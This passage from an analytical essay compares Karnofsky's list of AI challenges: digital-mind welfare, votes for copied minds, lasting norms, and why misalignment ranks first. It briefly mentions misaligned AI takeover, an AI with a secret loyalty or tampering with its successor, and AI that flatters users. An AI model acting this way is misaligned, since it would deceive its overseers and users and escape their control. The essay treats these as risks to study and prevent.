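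Bad treatment of digital minds could persist for the same reasons factory farming has. An industry would come to depend on it, and the victims could not defend themselves. Abuse would also be easy to hide, since someone could create, imprison and abuse a digital mind inside a private computer. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want AI companies to store enough information to reconstruct their most advanced systems later, and suggest spending perhaps 0.1 percent of the cost of running an AI on this. A future society could then revive and compensate mistreated minds, although it could not erase what had happened to them.

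They also recommend that the largest AI organizations make someone responsible for the interests of digital minds, and that a developer change at least one real system out of concern for its welfare, to set a precedent. Anthropic has followed the first recommendation. By July 2025 it had a full-time employee working on model welfare and was trying to hire another, according to Karnofsky, who works there. His examples of practical measures include letting an AI end a conversation and asking it about its preferences in several ways to see whether the answers are consistent. These steps require few resources and are easy to reverse, so a developer can take them without accepting that current AI can suffer.

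### Votes for copies

Voting rights would be much harder to reverse. Suppose an electorate splits 510,000 to 490,000, and one supporter of the losing side is a digital person who can vote. She makes 20,001 copies of herself, each with a vote. Her side now has 510,001 votes and wins by one. If each copy can also copy itself, 15 rounds of doubling are enough.

Requiring a two-thirds majority for important decisions would barely help, because her side would then need 530,000 copies, which takes only 20 rounds. A ban on engineering minds to hold particular political beliefs would not help either, because she formed her opinions in the ordinary way. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either regulate the creation of such minds or modify "one person, one vote".

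Restricting copying would keep every existing person's vote equal and protect programs such as a basic income, which could not pay for an unlimited number of new recipients. But the state would have to know what was running on privately owned computers. Bostrom and Shulman accept this and suggest limiting the intrusion by using a digital inspector with full access, which could report whether a crime was taking place and then discard its memories of everything else. This works only if people can trust whoever controls the inspectors.

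The alternative is to restrict votes. If all the copies had to share one vote with the original, the result would stay at 510,000 to 490,000 however many she made. Officials would need a reliable register of who had copied whom, but would not have to limit anyone's reproduction. Sharing a vote seems fair at first, when the copies are nearly identical, but less fair 30 years later, when they have different jobs, friends and opinions. As a compromise, Bostrom and Shulman suggest considering limits on the political power of copies that someone mass-produced illegally, which would remove much of the incentive to make them. They note that two beings can have equal moral status without a right to equal treatment in every respect.

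Another possibility is to make new copies of digital minds wait about 18 years before they can vote. Human parents who want to outvote their neighbors have to wait that long for each child to grow up, and the child may disagree with them. The wait would give the copies time to diverge and everyone else time to respond. A patient faction could still win eventually, so the waiting period would probably need to be combined with a limit on the number of copies.

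Under uncertainty, there is a strong argument for starting with the stricter rule. A legislature can give copies full voting rights later, but once copies are a majority, nobody can democratically take those rights away without their agreement. However, if digital people deserve the vote, the early ones will live under laws they had no say in. That is a serious injustice, and a human majority that benefited from it might never end it.

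### Norms that might outlast the technology

Copies of digital minds could make a political opinion permanent by outnumbering everyone else. Karnofsky also raises the possibility that values persist because they change more slowly than technology. On Cold Takes, he imagines one society with strong protections for animals and another with little regard for them. After explosive progress, both are technologically advanced, but the first still treats animals well and the second still treats them badly. He thinks the same might be true of religious values or of social liberalism and conservatism.

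If so, improving attitudes to animals before transformative AI arrives could be far more valuable than doing so afterward. It might also benefit AIs. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to reach a moral status comparable to that of some animals before it reaches that of humans, and they think such AIs should have protections similar to those animals ought to have. A society that already takes animal suffering seriously would find it easier to accept those protections.

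Values might not persist through so much change, though. Even if attitudes usually change slowly, 200 years of technological progress in a few months might change them directly. Bostrom and Shulman warn that important values could be fragile when AI shapes culture and propaganda, and that societies may have to protect them deliberately. Technology could also make the attitudes matter less. If meat grown without animals became cheaper than farmed meat, even the indifferent society might close its farms.

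AI could also make norms far more durable. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people could build AIs to enforce a constitution or treaty and copy them exactly, so that each generation had the same commitments as the last. Such enforcers could protect minority rights or keep a tyrant in power equally well. This form of lock-in would preserve a rule's mistakes along with its good parts.

Karnofsky's doubt about designing policies in advance, which he also raises about unemployment, applies to all of these topics. He asks whether anyone can now say which digital entities should have rights, or which uses of AI should come first, and expect the answer to hold up. Bostrom and Shulman respond to a similar worry by advising against making too many specific, permanent choices early on, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them. They would rather secure enough time for careful reflection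 and let the long-term future depend on its outcome.

That advice favors general protections over detailed ones. For example, a duty to appoint someone to represent beings that cannot argue for their own interests might still apply to digital minds, unlike a law on cage size. Bostrom and Shulman point out that existing AI systems, like most animals, would depend on human advocates.

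## Why Karnofsky ranked misalignment first, and how others responded

Karnofsky's doubt that anyone can design good rules for a radically different world also helps explain why he puts misaligned AI first. His ranking depends on both each problem's stakes and how sure he is about what to do, and much of the argument depends on the second.

### The 2023 ranking

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky writes that misaligned AI seems likely unless people take specific steps to prevent it, and that these steps are far from straightforward. He also sees real hope of preventing it, and thinks the odds of success improve as more people understand the danger. He thinks preventing misalignment is underrated compared with the more intuitive aim of getting people one likes to build powerful AI first. The other five problems seem irrelevant to him if misaligned AI takes over.

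That last reason shows only that work on the other problems is wasted in futures where AI takes over. Work on the rights of digital minds, for example, keeps 90 percent of its value if the chance of takeover is 10 percent, and 10 percent of its value if the chance is 90 percent. According to 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky in 2025 put the chance of things going well at roughly 50 percent, even if humanity stays reckless. If every bad outcome were an AI takeover, work on the other problems would lose about half its value. That loss would be offset if each person could achieve twice as much on one of those problems.

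Karnofsky claimed in January 2023 that misalignment was underrated. By late 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were publicly backing a slowdown, so the danger gets more attention than it did then, though perhaps still not enough.

Karnofsky is most confident in two very broad ideas: it is bad if AI systems defeat humanity to pursue their own goals, and it is good if good decision-makers make the key decisions. Neither idea requires knowing what laws or values a future society will need, whereas someone who spent ten years campaigning for a rule about votes for copies might discover that it was the wrong rule. Because Karnofsky also finds it hard to tell who the good decision-makers are, misalignment is the problem where he has the fewest doubts about both the goal and the usual ways of pursuing it.

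This is a reason to be careful about lobbying for detailed laws on digital minds, but it doesn't make digital minds less important. It may even be a reason to study them, since research could reduce the uncertainty. Karnofsky likewise wishes more people were thinking about early applications, new life forms and lasting policies.

### How good would a future without catastrophe be?

The ranking also depends on the guess in Karnofsky's appendix that a future without catastrophe is reasonably likely to be good. Preventing catastrophe would then secure much of what matters, but if the guess is wrong, a world that solves alignment could still waste most of its opportunities.

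His optimism comes partly from a guess about why life has improved. He suspects that most people would like to be generous, fair and nonviolent if it required no sacrifice, and that wealth and technology make the sacrifice smaller. Better social science might also help people get respect and happiness without pushing others down, unless their deep desire is to be better off than others.

Karnofsky uses working hours to illustrate the danger of unrestrained competition. Today, even a ruthless chief executive gives employees time off, because workers insist on it. A company staffed by digital people could copy its most productive worker just as she sits down at her desk, and never give any of the copies a break. Such companies might outgrow all others. Karnofsky's partial answer is that these companies would still have investors, who could be ordinary people spending the profits on pleasant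 lives. That would benefit the investors but not the copies, who might be most of the population.

In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill asks how close the future will come to the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. This is a higher standard than Karnofsky's, which is whether the future will be better than today, or better than nothing. MacAskill's view is roughly that humanity has a better than 80 percent chance of avoiding extinction and permanent disempowerment this century, but that its future will then be worth less than 10 percent of the best one.

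If those figures are exact, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percent of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. Making the future perfect if humanity survives would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving the surviving future from 10 to 12.5 percent of the best would add the same 2 points as making survival certain.

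The ratio depends heavily on the inputs. If S is the chance of survival and F is the value of the future given survival, the ratio equals S(1 − F) / [F(1 − S)]. Someone who puts both at 80 percent, or both at 10 percent, gets a ratio of 1, so neither problem is larger. Even a pessimist about AI takeover might therefore find as much at stake in the quality of the future as in survival.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, his co-author on two of the essays, defend the low figure by imagining a "common-sense utopia." In it, a hundred billion people live freely and happily, without war or environmental destruction, and animals hardly suffer. They argue that this world could still lose most of its potential value through a single flaw. It might stay in one solar system when a galaxy could hold billions of times as much flourishing. It might treat digital beings as property. Its people might be wrong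 about what makes a life go well, and fill the world with blissful minds that have no friendships or knowledge when those things matter too.

They treat the value of the future as a product of such factors, so moderate failures compound. For example, a future that scored 60 percent on each of five factors would achieve only 0.6⁵, or less than 8 percent, of the best possible value.

Whether to accept this depends on what it means for one future to be worth 10 percent of another. MacAskill and Moorhouse define such comparisons through gambles. A near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and early extinction is better than a guarantee of the other future. So anyone who rates the common-sense utopia at 10 percent has to think that an 11 percent chance of the best future and an 89 percent chance of extinction is better than a guarantee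 of the utopia. Many people will find this hard to believe and conclude that the utopia is worth much more than 10 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view is not intuitively obvious, and add that it could still be wrong to take such a gamble on other people's behalf.

The factor of 36 also compares only the size of the two problems. MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his perspective, and claims only that work on survival and work on the quality of the future are roughly comparable. To address Karnofsky's worry about choosing goals, he proposes aiming for an intermediate state he calls viatopia, in which the risk of catastrophe is low, many futures are still possible and people make major decisions thoughtfully. Viatopia is an easier goal than a particular utopia, although people would still disagree about what counts as thoughtful.

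### The 2025 revision

By July 2025 Karnofsky ranked the problems closer together, telling 80,000 Hours that takeover by AI and takeover by a human using AI were "in the ballpark of each other" in importance. He guessed that a human takeover was less likely, though perhaps not by much, but would probably be worse, because a human ruler is more likely to be vindictive or to want others to suffer. He still thought misalignment was probably the bigger problem, but that the people he usually works with had focused on it slightly too much.

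His goal had also changed. In 2023, the alternative to working on misalignment was mostly to help good decision-makers take the lead, which required knowing who they were. Making it hard for anyone to seize power does not require this knowledge, so it avoids one of his main reasons for ranking power imbalances lower. Some of the safeguards might also help with both power grabs and misalignment. For example, the training records that could expose an AI's secret loyalty to an executive might also reveal an AI tampering with its successor.

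Karnofsky had also become more hopeful about finding useful things to do. The 39 projects he described in the interview include policies on the welfare of AI models and on relationships between people and AI, alongside studies of deceptive models. These are modest steps, and none requires deciding what rights digital minds should have. But they show that people can do useful work on problems other than misalignment while still uncertain about the ultimate goal.

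### The list as a checklist

Readers can also take a plan that assumes alignment succeeds and ask, under each of the overview's remaining headings, what could still go wrong. Karnofsky doesn't propose this use. One such plan is for a single national project to build aligned AI before anyone else and then use it to solve the world's other problems.

| Heading | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
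| Power imbalances | The AI does exactly what the project's leader wants, including helping the leader take over. |
| Early applications | Officials first use the AI to win political arguments, and the public reasons worse about every later decision. |
| New life forms | The project runs millions of copies that may have interests of their own, and nobody is responsible for protecting them. |
| Persistent policies and norms | The project writes rules in a hurry and builds them into every later system. |
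| Speed of development | Legislators have weeks to respond to inventions that would otherwise have arrived over decades. |

The exercise finds gaps in a plan but doesn't show which is most serious. A plan that has an answer for every row may still be unsafe, since Karnofsky guesses that he has "only scratched the surface." He leaves out the ownership of resources in space, for example. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the first wave of settlement could claim nearly everything humanity will ever be able to reach.

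The rows should also be filled in together, because a remedy for one problem can worsen another. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that merging AI development into a single project would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but increase the risk that a few people take control. Rights for digital beings might give them less reason to seize power by force, but could also restrict the methods developers use to align them. Misalignment therefore has to stay on the checklist even when the plan assumes it is solved.

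### Other lists

Hardly anyone seems to have replied to the overview directly, but several people wrote similar lists, some of which cite it. MacAskill called the overview "excellent" in early 2024, when he announced that he would focus on governing explosive growth. He thought this work was about as important as alignment, not dramatically harder to make progress on and much more neglected, so an extra person would probably do more good there. That is almost the reverse of Karnofsky's 2023 ranking, and they differ mainly on tractability.

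A longer list posted on an effective altruism forum around the same time also mentions Karnofsky's discussion. The list goes well beyond his headings, covering how to make AI reason wisely about philosophy and how to give AI preferences that other intelligent life could easily satisfy.

Lukas Finnveden, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote the most practical list, Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024). Finnveden groups the projects into governance during explosive growth, helping people reach accurate beliefs, the rights of digital minds, backup plans in case alignment fails, and making AI better at cooperation. The proposals include an organization that uses AI to investigate important questions and laws against harmful AI persuasion. Finnveden writes that most of the projects would be valuable even if aligned AI were guaranteed.

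In an earlier memo, Finnveden tried to compare such topics with alignment by importance, neglectedness and tractability. One was the danger that AI, for example through very powerful persuasion, derails human deliberation, the process by which societies work out what to believe and do. Finnveden thought it was easy to defend the view that 10 percent of the value of the future was at stake, and reasonable to put the figure much higher. People in effective altruism had spent fewer than 10 person-years studying the topic in the context of very fast technological progress, and Finnveden knew of no especially relevant work elsewhere. The topic's tractability was "very unclear."

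Those are rough guesses, and the count of person-years is now out of date, but they show why a topic can deserve attention before anyone knows how to make progress on it. Finnveden thinks most problems differ in tractability by a factor of no more than 100. Suppose a topic is as important as alignment but has a hundredth of its workforce. If each doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress, extra work on that topic would be more valuable than extra work on alignment, unless the topic was at least a hundred times harder. The first few researchers would also help everyone else by finding out how hard it is.

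MacAskill and Moorhouse cover the widest range, adding space, new competitive pressures, the chance to share enormous wealth and "unknown unknowns" to topics Karnofsky had raised. MacAskill had already recommended the overview, but their paper cites only a different Karnofsky piece, on commitments that take effect when AI reaches a dangerous level of ability. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) is narrower and covers harmful or reckless human choices that could cause an existential catastrophe even after alignment succeeds.

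The overlap between these lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the people involved know one another. Finnveden thanks Moorhouse and Carl Shulman for comments and says few of the ideas in the series are original.

### Leaving the rest to aligned AI

A common objection is that these lists are unnecessary. If AI is misaligned, it takes over and the other problems don't matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve those problems, and it will do so far better than anyone could today. Finnveden thinks this argument is "pretty good" but not decisive.

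A commenter on *Alignment is not all you need*, a forum essay with a similar list, discussed the distribution of power. The commenter argued that if the winner of the AI race means well, nobody should want the winner to share the AI with people who might not, and if the winner means badly, nobody will be able to force the winner to share it. The commenter also saw no need for humans to keep control of the economy once AI is aligned with human values.

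The meaning of "aligned" shifts in this reasoning. An AI aligned with human values might well look after everyone, but an AI that pursues the goals its developers intended is also aligned in the usual sense, and those goals could include a coup. The argument about the winner also leaves out the period before anyone has won, when people can still influence who is in a position to win and what limits they face.

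MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people should leave many problems for later. Searching by hand for new drugs makes little sense if AI will soon do it much faster. Nanotechnology will probably arrive late enough that preparing for it now has limited value, though they would like a few people to develop expertise. They object to postponing problems that arrive before AI can help with them. For instance, someone could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and then control the superintelligence that might have restored the balance of power. Finnveden makes the same point about persuasion, which could become very powerful before AI is any good at finding defenses.

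Other opportunities disappear early. The last major space treaty is nearly 60 years old, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect new agreements around 2027, which could set precedents for far more valuable resources. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, so those in office when superintelligence arrives may have won their positions well before then. Finnveden doubts that the world's nations could agree on a form of global governance in less than a month, even with excellent AI advice.

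Agreements to share power, like the ones Karnofsky suggested between equally matched rivals, also have to be made before anyone has won, so a superintelligent adviser might come too late to help. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that before there is a winner, a country would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them, because the first 20 percent would already give it most of what it wants.

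Finally, leaders have to use the help AI offers. Officials in sensitive jobs often can't use the best AI models because of procurement and security rules, and some will ignore advice they dislike. An AI that flatters its users could make this worse. People can work on all of this today without knowing what advice a superintelligence would give.

The objection is therefore useful for deciding what to postpone. It is a reason to put off deciding how to divide up the galaxy, but a much weaker reason to put off limiting any one person's power, because those limits have to be in place before the AI arrives.

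### Preventing takeover and nothing else

Another critic thought MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper left out the only question that mattered. The critic put the chance of takeover by superintelligent AI at about 90 percent, and argued that nobody has shown it is possible, even in principle, to align or control such AI. In the critic's view, the other challenges arise only if humans stay in charge. The critic saw a global ban on building superintelligence as the only practical answer, and thought it would also remove nearly all of the other problems.

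Moorhouse replied that a risk can ruin everything else without deserving every resource. A car crash on the way to the ceremony would ruin a wedding, but nobody spends the whole wedding budget on car safety. The critic answered that crashes are unlikely, and compared the situation to one of the couple joining a Mars mission that half the engineers on the guest list expect to be a death trap. In that case, the critic argued, spending everything on stopping the mission would make sense.

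Both analogies depend on the probability of takeover, so Moorhouse's numerical example is more useful. Suppose one person puts that probability at 60 percent and another at 1 percent, and both think work against takeover and work on other problems are equally tractable and neglected. The first person should consider work against takeover 60 times as important as the second does. But work on other problems matters only if there is no takeover, so the first should value it 40/99, or about 0.4, times as much as the second does. At the critic's 90 percent, the figure falls to 10/99, or about 0.1. That would justify moving most people to work against takeover, but work on other problems would still have some value.

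The critic's "nothing else" conclusion depends on the claim about the ban, which is questionable. A ban would postpone most of the problems Karnofsky lists, but governments would have to monitor computing closely to enforce it, which raises the question of who would control that monitoring. AI short of superintelligence could still manipulate people or help a ruler take power. If the ban ended, people would face the postponed problems with whatever preparation they had done in the meantime.

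Other problems might still matter after an AI takeover. Forethought's series includes projects that would be most valuable if misaligned AI were inevitable, on the grounds that some misaligned systems would be much worse than others. Finnveden suggests studying how AI personalities generalize from training, to find traits that developers can easily influence. Such work might make a system less cruel or more willing to cooperate, even if it ignored its developers' wishes. This is a poor substitute for alignment, and nobody knows whether the traits would last once the system was powerful enough to change itself.
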